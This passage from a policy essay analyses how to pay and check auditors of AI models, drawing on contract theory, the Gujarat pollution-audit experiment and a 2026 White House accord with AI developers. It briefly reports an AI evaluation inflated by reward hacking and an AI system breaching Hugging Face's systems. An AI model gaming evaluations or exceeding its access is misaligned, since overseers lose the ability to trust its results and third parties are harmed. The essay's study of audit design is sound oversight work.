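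The payer could save more if it were free to pay extra after an inspection. It could inspect half as often and double the payment that follows an inspection, which would leave the evaluator's average pay unchanged, and then do the same again. Similarly, planting flaws in a quarter of audits would raise the bonus to $667,000 but keep expected pay the same and cut planting costs to a quarter.

Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues prove in *Clause for Concern* that a payer with this freedom generally has no best contract, because inspecting less often and paying more after each inspection is always cheaper. In the extreme, the evaluator would work for a tiny chance of an enormous sum. They suggest ruling this out either by forbidding the payer to pay more after an inspection than without one, or by assuming that the payer can't commit to how often it will inspect.

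The second assumption is realistic for audits. Once the report arrives, an inspection costs money and can't change how hard the evaluator worked, so the payer will be tempted to skip it. The payer will inspect only if it expects the savings on the evaluator's pay to at least cover the cost of the inspection. Saig and colleagues give an example in which inspecting at random cuts the payer's total cost from 6.6 to about 6.4 under the first restriction and 6.3 under the second.

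### Paying for agreement with later reviewers

Other people often review an audit after the first auditor finishes. A payer might wait for the final verdict and reward the first auditor if it is correct. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) shows that this reward can stop depending on the first auditor's effort.

Ye's model has two possible verdicts, which we can call safe and unsafe. Let *S* be the probability that a correct first verdict leads to a correct final one, and *R* the probability that reviewers repair a mistaken first verdict. If effort raises the chance of a correct first verdict by Δ, it raises the chance of a correct final verdict by

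Δ(*S* − *R*)

and the chance that the first and final verdicts agree by

Δ(*S* + *R* − 1).

Suppose reviewers keep 95% of the first auditor's correct verdicts and repair 90% of the mistaken ones. The final verdict is then almost equally likely to be correct whether the first auditor was right or wrong, so its correctness is weak evidence about that auditor's work. Agreement between the first and final verdicts is much stronger evidence, because the final verdict matches a correct first verdict 95% of the time and a mistaken one only 10% of the time. If reviewers simply copy the first verdict, agreement is certain and provides no evidence, while the final verdict is exactly as accurate as the first. When a bonus for agreement and a bonus for a correct final verdict both encourage effort, the agreement bonus can be smaller whenever reviewers repair more than half of mistakes.

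Ye works through an example in which effort raises the accuracy of the first verdict from 55% to 65%. Each reviewer sees only the previous verdict and one new piece of evidence. If effort costs $100,000, Ye's figures imply these bonuses:

| Reviewers | Mistakes repaired | Bonus for a correct final verdict | Bonus for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | $1.8 million | $5.5 million |
| 3 | 53% | $3.7 million | $3.1 million |
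| 10 | 69% | $15 million | $2.2 million |
| 40 | 75% | $140 million | $2.0 million |

If the payer could compare the first verdict directly with the truth, a bonus of $1 million would be enough. Agreement between the two audits is useful mainly when the payer never learns the truth, which is common after a null result.

However, Ye's main model assumes that the two possible answers are equally likely, whereas 95% of the models in the constructed audit have no flaw. If the scan is left out and a diligent second auditor repeats the audit independently, a diligent first auditor will agree with the second 98.4% of the time. An idle one that always reports no flaw will agree 96% of the time. The bonus for agreement would have to be about $4.2 million, and the payer would owe it after almost every audit.

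Paying only when both auditors find a flaw is much cheaper. This happens in 3.2% of audits if the first auditor is diligent and never if it idles, so a bonus of about $3.1 million gives a diligent auditor an expected pay of $100,000. Ye reaches a similar conclusion for unequal odds: the payer should reward the combinations of verdicts most characteristic of diligent work, rather than agreement in general. But this brings back the original problem that careful auditors go unpaid for most null results.

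### Shared blind spots and collusion

Agreement is also weaker evidence when auditors use the same methods. Suppose reviewers repair only 45% of the first auditor's mistakes, instead of 90%, because they share the first auditor's blind spots. In Ye's formula, the effect of effort on agreement falls from 0.85Δ to 0.40Δ, so the bonus has to more than double. A payer that never learns the truth may not notice the problem, because the auditors now agree more often.

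When an auditor finds a real flaw with an unusual method, reviewers who can't reproduce the finding may reject it, and the auditor then loses the bonus for being right. Paying for agreement with reviewers therefore encourages auditors to use the methods they expect reviewers to use.

If both auditors' pay depends on agreement, they can collude by writing "no serious flaw" without doing any work and collect every time. The same thing can happen without collusion, because an auditor who expects the other to idle has little reason to work. Ye avoids this by assuming that reviewers care only about reaching the correct verdict and gain nothing from the first auditor's bonus.

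In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) look for contracts that make every worker exert effort, whatever they expect the others to do. The manager in their model knows the answer to one task. Workers have different tasks, and closely related tasks are more likely to have the same answer. The manager first uses the known answer to check the worker with the most closely related task. That worker now has a reason to work whatever the others do, so the manager can use that worker's report to check the next worker, and so on down a chain.

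Checks run in only one direction along the chain of workers. Letting workers check each other can reduce what the manager pays, but then each worker's incentive depends on the other's effort, and both may idle. The one-way chain costs more because the manager ignores useful information from workers further down.

Checking one worker's report against another's also costs more when their tasks are less alike. If two tasks have the same answer 90% of the time, a worker who guesses matches the other report half the time. The bonus for matching must then be $250,000 to make work that costs the worker $100,000 worthwhile, and expected pay is $225,000. If the answers match only 60% of the time, the bonus is $1 million and expected pay is $600,000. A manager therefore has a reason to assign similar tasks even when more varied ones would provide more information. In AI audits, the teams that are cheapest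 to check against each other are also likely to have the same blind spots.

Ichihashi and colleagues suggest giving most workers widely spread tasks and a few workers closely related tasks with large bonuses, without revealing who is in which group. As the closely related assignments become rarer and their bonuses grow, the scheme has the same practical weakness as very rare inspections.

A payer of AI audits could start a chain of checks with a planted flaw, because it already knows what the auditor should find. It could use the plant to check one auditor and that auditor's report to check another. This would keep auditors from idling just because they expected others to idle, but it would not stop the first auditor from selling its answers to the second. To prevent that, the payer would have to keep each auditor from seeing the other's report until both had finished.

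### Repeating the whole audit

Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the US regulator of financial auditors. They suggest that, among other inspection methods, this body could have a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat an audit. They also want to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They ask for reports detailed enough that another auditor with the same access could reproduce the main steps.

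Repeating the reported steps would expose an auditor who had invented results or left out failed tests. Comparing only the conclusions would reveal much less, because in the constructed audit a diligent repeat finds nothing 96% of the time, even if the first auditor did no work. So the second auditor needs to examine the first one's transcripts and tools, or test a model with a planted flaw.

A full repeat costs another $100,000, more than the $83,000 at which inspections stopped being worthwhile as an incentive. Repeating one audit in ten at random would add only $10,000 to the average bill but would deter idling much less. The developer would also have to give another organisation access to its confidential systems.

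A second audit can still be worth buying for the flaws it finds. If the first auditor was diligent, an independent second audit finds a missed flaw in 0.8% of models, at a cost of $12.5 million per flaw. If the first auditor idled, the cost falls to $2.5 million. A payer might well accept either price for a flaw that could cause a catastrophe. The payer learns more about effort from second audits when there is always something to measure, as in the back-checks of pollution readings in a field experiment in Gujarat.

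## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and a change of payer

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants, and sent second teams to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results.

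### The old contract

Gujarat's High Court introduced outside audits in 1996 because the regulator's own inspections were failing. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the regulator.

Accreditation did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat, even though the formal rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a survey of audit systems with lessons for AI, found accreditation schemes in every system where the audited party selects and pays the auditor.

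The prices alone gave reason to suspect that auditors were skipping work. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, and plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average. A genuine audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. The market price therefore did not meet the participation constraint for honest work, and auditors could make a profit only by skipping measurements. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but evidently too few plants wanted accuracy.

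The economists hired engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the two sets of readings at plants under the old contract looked very different:

| Reading | Auditors | Second teams |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
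| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Auditors' readings could cluster just under a limit without fraud if plants cleaned up only as much as the law requires, or if the government set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the second teams' readings would have clustered there too, and they did not. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

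The second teams also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please a client had no reason to overstate the client's pollution, so some auditors probably never took the measurements but instead wrote down a number that would pass. The old contract therefore suffered from hidden effort as well as from a payer who preferred a clean report.

### The new contract

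The economists put 233 plants on a new contract for the 2009 and 2010 audits, chosen at random, and left 240 on the old one. The new contract had four parts:

| Part | Terms | Change to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The economists chose each plant's auditor | A plant could no longer hire a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever it found | The plant stopped being the payer, and the fee covered the average cost of honest work |
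| Random back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings without warning, typically about 10 days later | The payer could verify part of the work |
| Accuracy pay, in the second year only | 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees per audit | The payer rewarded agreement with the second reading |

The economists raised the pool's money for the study, so the experiment did not test whether plants would pay into such a pool.

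The higher fee made honest work affordable but did not by itself give auditors a reason to do it. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to the plant, taking samples and analysing them added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. An auditor who invented the readings would have received the same 45,000-rupee fee in the first year and avoided these costs.

Back-checks made this riskier. In the first year, 18 firms audited the 163 plants that were on the new contract and submitted reports, or about nine plants each. If each visit had an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, a firm that visited nine plants three times each had less than a 1% chance of avoiding back-checks entirely. The first-year contract set no penalty for inaccuracy, but an auditor could still fear losing its certification or its place in the scheme.

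For the second year, the economists scored each auditor by the average gap between its readings and the back-checks, after adjusting for how much each pollutant normally varies. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000. Because the bonus depended on rank, the payer didn't need to know in advance how closely two honest readings would agree. A weakness of the published formula is that readings too high for one pollutant can cancel out readings too low for another.

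The bonus was also too small to pay for the work. An auditor that moved from the lowest rate to the highest earned 17,500 rupees more per audit, less than the 26,000 it could save by not measuring. A selfish auditor would have needed another reason to take the samples, such as fear of decertification. But once it had taken them, even a small bonus could persuade it to report the results truthfully, unless the plant offered a larger bribe.

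Paying auditors for accuracy also eases the conflict between independence and effort. The auditors earned more for accurate work, whether the plant passed or failed.

### Effects on reports and pollution

Near the end of the second year, the economists also sent second teams to plants on the old contract, without warning the auditors. Comparing the two groups, they found that the new contract cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. It also removed about 70% of the average understatement of pollution. Some false reporting remained. For particulate matter, auditors reported 39% of readings just under the limit, compared with 14% for the second teams.

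In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both contracts, and they reported more violations at plants on the new contract than at those on the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from hiring better auditors. The comparison also makes it unlikely that auditors behaved better merely because they had more money or knew they were in a study.

About 30% of plants on the new contract still submitted no audit report each year, and the rate was not significantly different under the old contract.

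The economists measured pollution at both groups of plants between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new contract. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research centre the economists are affiliated with, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants on the old contract. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

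The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, which had a reason to change because the regulator was likely to act on honest reports about them. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

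Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and that the lower pollution is worth $7,300. They warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if the second teams began to collude with the auditors.

### Which part of the contract worked

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant on the new contract received the same package. Testing every combination of the four would have divided the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group for reliable estimates.

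The parts also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would want a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose work wasn't back-checked could take the fee without doing the work, or accept a bribe. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, randomly assigned auditors would still invent them.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the other three parts of the contract, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. Auditors under the new contract reported more pollution in the first year, which means the other three parts had an effect without the bonus. Their readings then declined over the year, probably because plants were polluting less. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants on the old contract.

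The jump suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but other things changed at the same time. The economists used first-year readings to show each auditor how the score worked, so some auditors may have responded to the feedback instead of the money. They also reassigned plants to auditors, and the number of audit firms on the new contract rose from 18 to 27. No one back-checked the old-contract plants until late in the second year, so the jump is in reported pollution, not measured accuracy.

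The evidence for the back-checks themselves is weaker. After second teams began visiting plants on the old contract, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked at one of these plants reported more accurately at such plants, probably because they realised that those plants could now be checked.

### What governments did next

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. In 2015, J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that new guidelines required random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed price. But 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still only reading the reports, and nobody was repeating measurements on site. A former official said the regulator had taken up only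 the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suggests that staffing, money and the influence of existing auditors may have held back the checks.

Later audits had serious gaps. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes a review of audit reports from 26 plants, including power stations and refineries. The review found mismatches between the audits' air readings and those from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The review cannot show whether the reform failed, because it had no comparison group and readings taken on different days can differ without any misreporting. It does show that the regulator was not following up obvious problems.

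Other states were slower to change. A circular from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) set out a version closer to a central pool, in which plants would pay the board a set fee and the board would choose auditors at random and pay them. 3ie reported that Odisha had not made any such change as of 2019.

India's national Environment Audit Rules followed in 2025. The rules assign projects to auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment, including who pays, to later guidelines.

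Evidence from Italy comes closer to testing random assignment by itself. In 2011, a reform ended mayors' power to appoint the auditors of their towns' budgets and introduced random assignment. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) estimates the reform's effect using differences in when it reached each town. Towns ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, largely because they raised more tax. The gains were greatest where auditors had been most likely to side with the mayor, and were also larger where auditors had more expertise. Better budgets are only indirect evidence that the audits became more accurate.

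### Which AI evaluations a second team could repeat

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant, at the same place and by the same method, within days. Many AI evaluations can't be repeated this way, though some can.

| Evaluation | Can a second team repeat it within days at modest cost? | Possible back-check |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests with a fixed model, tools and budget | Yes | Rerun a random fifth of the tasks |
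| A reported jailbreak | Yes | Enter the same prompt several times |
| Specialists' ratings of a model's answers | Partly | Have other specialists rate the saved answers |
| Open-ended red-teaming that finds nothing | No | Read the transcripts or plant a flaw |
| Malicious fine-tuning | No | Test the finished model again |
| A review based on interviews and internal documents | No | Recalculate some figures from the same data |

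Re-checking suits automated tests best. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests would cost about $3,550 per model at the average price given earlier, so rerunning a fifth of them would cost about $710. A stored model may be easier to re-check than a factory, whose pollution can change between visits, but the developer has to keep the same version available and both teams have to use the same settings.

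A model's answers vary, so the second team has to compare success rates instead of single answers. Suppose an evaluator reports that 5% of attacks on a model succeed when the true rate is 15%. A hundred similar automated attempts are enough for the second team to expose the error, because the chance of seeing five or fewer successes is only about 1 in 600.

Unannounced checks could also catch a developer that gives evaluators a specially prepared model. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, but they didn't know when a back-check would come. A second team could similarly buy access to the released model as an ordinary customer and rerun some of the tests.

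But a second team that repeats a flawed test will repeat its error. A rerun of METR's GPT-5.4 evaluation, scored the same way, might well have reproduced the inflated first estimate, which METR corrected only after human reviewers found reward hacking. If auditors were paid for accuracy as in Gujarat, two teams that both missed the reward hacking would have earned the top rate.

Some of the most important evaluations are among the hardest to repeat, such as searches for unknown dangers and judgements about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. A central pool and random assignment could still make the evaluators who do this work less dependent on the developer. But the economists in Gujarat tested those changes together with back-checks, so the 80% fall in false reports is a poor guide to what the changes would achieve without back-checks.

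Random assignment is also harder when evaluators are few and specialised. Any certified firm in the experiment could measure the required pollutants, but an expert in cyberattacks cannot replace one in biology. A payer would have to draw at random from the qualified evaluators in each field, and some fields may have only two or three.

New evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. If set-up takes 15 days, as in the earlier example, it uses 15% of one 100-day audit but 5% of three such audits at the same developer. However, longer assignments also give the evaluator and the developer more time to become friendly.

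## The White House accord and developers who hire their own auditors

Under Gujarat's old contract, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. Six AI companies have agreed to hire auditors in much the same way. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI.

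### The accord and its deadlines

The two-page accord covers companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
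3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord creates no legal duties and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding."

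The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan lists what each company has now promised:

| What the company promises | Due |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
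| Minimum in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent board committee (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no date for the audit itself, so a company could meet the second deadline by signing a contract for work that starts much later. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. Until those standards exist, an auditor has little to measure a company against except what the two negotiate.

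The auditor's job also seems to have changed. In September, it was to assess whether a company's controls worked. In the White House's December statement, which Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls could consist mostly of reading procedures and interviewing staff, while monitoring model safety seems to require testing the models. A company could probably satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor to do either job.

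### The evaluators Anthropic has named

The Reuters report names no auditor and gives no scope or payment rule for any of the six companies. Some may have chosen auditors without announcing it, and OpenAI already has outside assessors whose fees don't depend on their findings. Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which cites the accord. Anthropic was also in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

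Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will work inside Anthropic as an *embedded evaluator*, with access like an employee's. It will red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. That figure does not show what Accenture will earn from an evaluation.

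Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and helps other businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report could hurt its own business. But Anthropic has a reason not to offend such a large customer, so Accenture may find it easier to criticise Anthropic than a small firm would.

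On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed a letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories say that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report. Accenture's use of Claude Code seems to break the first condition, and direct payment by Anthropic makes the last one hard to meet.

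METR's arrangement, with no fee and no veto for Anthropic, is closer to what they ask for. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic had broader rights over METR's study of how fast AI was speeding up its research, which came out three weeks later. METR says Anthropic could redact anything in that study that was not already public.

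EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said good evaluations depend on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face may itself become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

Some critics doubt that even the non-profit evaluators are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces links between the AI industry and many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations, through shared donors and staff who move between the two. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the Forum's own independence standard, AEF-1, does not cover recent employment at the developer, past consulting or pending job offers. The standard also cannot stop a developer from using future access as a reward.

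Even if an organisation refuses every fee, one of its evaluators can still hope for a job at the developer that would pay several times as much. The Forum could partly fix this by requiring a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have assessed.

### When the payer prefers a clean report

In the constructed audit, the payer wanted to find flaws and had to leave the evaluator a rent to make it search. A developer that wants a clean report does not need to pay that rent. A diligent evaluator reports a flaw in 4% of audits, while an idle one never does and costs less. The developer can offer a fee too low to cover careful work, so that careful firms turn it down.

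Whether a developer wants a clean report depends on how much of the harm from a flaw it would have to pay for. Suppose a reported flaw costs the developer $10 million in delays and bad publicity, and an undiscovered flaw does $100 million of harm on average.

- If the developer has to pay for all the harm, each finding saves it $90 million. A 4% chance of a finding is worth $3.6 million, so a $100,000 audit is a bargain.
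- If the developer pays for only 5% of the harm, an undiscovered flaw costs it $5 million. Each finding then leaves it $5 million worse off, and it would rather hire the idle evaluator.

The diligent audit pays for itself once the developer bears 12.5% of the harm. Nobody knows what share real developers would bear, but it isn't zero. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over its AI's breach of Hugging Face's systems, and that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

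Confidentiality can make a developer more willing to look for flaws. If the evaluator reports only to the company, a finding might cost $2 million instead of $10 million. The developer that bears 5% of the harm then gains $3 million from each finding, or $120,000 per audit on average, so it will pay $100,000 for a diligent search. But the public doesn't learn what the search found. The accord compromises by giving the auditor's report to a board committee that doesn't have to publish it.

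### What it would take to make an auditor report

Now suppose an auditor has found a serious flaw and knows that the developer will stop hiring it if it reports the flaw. It would lose $2 million in future fees, which for simplicity are all profit. If it stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the truth will come out. Let *L* be what exposure would cost the auditor. It reports honestly only if

0.05*L* ≥ $2 million,

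so exposure has to cost at least $40 million.

A small audit firm couldn't pay that. If it has $3 million in savings and expects $5 million in profit from its other clients, it can lose at most $8 million. That threat would keep it honest only if its silence had at least a 25% chance of being discovered. A $40 million fine would deter it no more than an $8 million fine, because either would bankrupt it.

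An auditor with more clients has more to lose, but even one that worked for all six signatories, at $2 million each, would have only $12 million in fees at stake. Deterring it from hiding a flaw would take at least a one-in-six chance of exposure. A large consulting firm could survive a $40 million loss, but it may also expect to earn more from the developer. At a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty has to be 20 times what the auditor gives up by being honest, so if the firm stood to lose $200 million by reporting a flaw, exposure would have to cost it $4 billion.

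A $40 million penalty makes an auditor report a flaw that it has already found. It does not make the auditor look for one. Suppose the penalty applies whenever a missed flaw comes to light, even if the auditor never knew about it. In the constructed audit, the expected costs are:

| | Idle auditor | Diligent, honest auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work | $0 | $100,000 |
| Future fees lost by reporting | $0 | 4% × $2 million = $80,000 |
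| Expected penalty | 5% × 5% × *L* | 1% × 5% × *L* |

Diligence is worthwhile for the auditor only if the penalty *L* is at least $90 million. Below that, the auditor is better off not knowing about flaws. A law that punished auditors only for hiding known flaws would strengthen the incentive not to look, because an auditor that never searches knows of no flaws to hide.

Raising the chance of exposure is more practical than raising the penalty. If re-checks, whistleblowers and incident reports exposed half of all missed flaws, a $9 million penalty would be enough to motivate both honesty and diligence. That is still slightly more than the small firm in this example could pay.

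### Supporters and critics of the accord

Supporters present the accord as a beginning. Duball reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. Trump argued that it is very hard to bring in outsiders who understand such complex models. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance preferred to work with the companies rather than regulate them.

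The best argument for the accord is speed. Congress was at an impasse on AI legislation, and six companies agreed to have auditors within about three months of signing. The board committee is also a useful safeguard, because it gives an auditor someone to report to besides the managers who want to release the model. It would be more useful if it also chose the auditor and set the auditor's fee, as US law requires for the financial audits of listed companies.

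Critics object mainly that the companies are checking themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and sounding optimistic. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called for "robust legal liability" and regulation. In the constructed example, liability would make a developer that prefers a clean report want to find flaws instead.

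In November, audit executives called for rules on auditors in two articles. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In the *Fortune* article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but points out that it does not specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or exclude the main risks from the audit. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

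The other article, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), is by Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a firm that sells compliance audits. According to the article's summary, a credible market would protect the public and keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both executives have a commercial interest in such rules, since stricter entry requirements would reduce competition and probably send business to firms like theirs. But the contract model supports their main point. A buyer who cannot judge quality, or doesn't want quality, will choose the cheaper audit, as most plants in Gujarat did. However, rules modelled on existing compliance work could shut out small technical groups that know more about AI. Desai acknowledges that assessing a whole system requires both kinds of expertise.

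### Who could hire the auditor instead

Developers would still bear the cost of audits under most alternatives to the accord. The alternatives differ more in who picks the auditor and why the payer wants an audit.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Who picks the auditor | What the payer wants to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Whether its controls work, or just that it passed |
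| Licensed verification organisations | Developer | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Whether it qualifies for a certificate |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer, through premiums | Insurer | How much it may have to pay in claims |
| Levy or regulator-run pool | Developers, through the levy | Regulator or pool | Whether the model is safe enough |

### Licensed verification organisations

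The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed *regulatory markets*, in which governments license private regulators and hold them to account, and AI developers must buy oversight from these regulators. The government decides what level of safety it wants, and the regulators work out how to measure it. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters say that lawmakers understand the technology less well than developers do and that fixed rules would soon be out of date.

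Lawmakers have taken up versions of this idea, as described in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI republished:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations. These would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.
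- California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session.
- Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that sets up a pilot lasting several years. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five organisations. Their certificates would help a developer defend itself in court but would not protect it completely.

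Virginia has also told a state commission to study the approach.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Competition would then reward leniency, unless the government noticed and withdrew licences. A licence helps by giving the auditor something to lose. In the earlier example, an auditor with a licence worth $40 million in future profit would report the flaw even if the chance of exposure were only 5%. Connecticut's limit of five licensed organisations could make each licence valuable, but it could also make the state reluctant to withdraw one, because developers would have only four organisations left.

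Legal protection can make the conflict of interest worse. A certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth more to a developer than an ordinary clean report, so the developer has more reason to look for a lenient certifier. The developer also bears less of the harm from flaws the certifier misses. A developer that would have paid for 20% of the harm, and so wanted a diligent auditor, might pay for only 5% with a certificate and prefer an idle auditor. This effect should be weaker in Connecticut, where the protection is only partial. The FRONTIER Act's reports to federal overseers should also help, if the overseers have the staff to read and check them.

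### Insurers as payers

AI Frontiers instead recommends requiring developers to buy liability insurance for harm their models cause. The insurer would assess the risk before setting a price, and would lose its own money if it missed a serious flaw.

This gives the payer a reason to want flaws found. Suppose that each undiscovered flaw leads to an average of $10 million in claims and that the developer has to fix any flaw an auditor finds. A diligent audit then saves the insurer 4% × $10 million = $400,000 and costs $100,000. The insurer also has no reason to punish an auditor for reporting a flaw, so the auditor no longer expects to lose $2 million in fees by reporting one.

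The insurer still can't see how hard the auditor works, but it could pay for findings, plant flaws or employ its own testers. Unlike a developer seeking a clean report, it has a financial reason to do so. It may also learn from its other customers which kinds of audit predict claims.

However, insurers have little experience with the rarest and worst harms. Insurance policies also normally cap payouts. If the cap is $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a model does $100 million of harm or $100 billion, so it will spend too little on preventing the larger disaster. It has no financial reason to look for harm that victims could not prove in court. It may also respond to a dangerous model by raising the premium instead of requiring a fix, or keep the audit secret from other insurers.

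Developers would still choose their insurer and could look for a lenient one. A lenient insurer would eventually lose money on its mistakes, but if serious claims take years to arrive, it could sell many underpriced policies first. Regulators would have to check that insurers held enough money to pay claims.

### Levies and regulator-run pools

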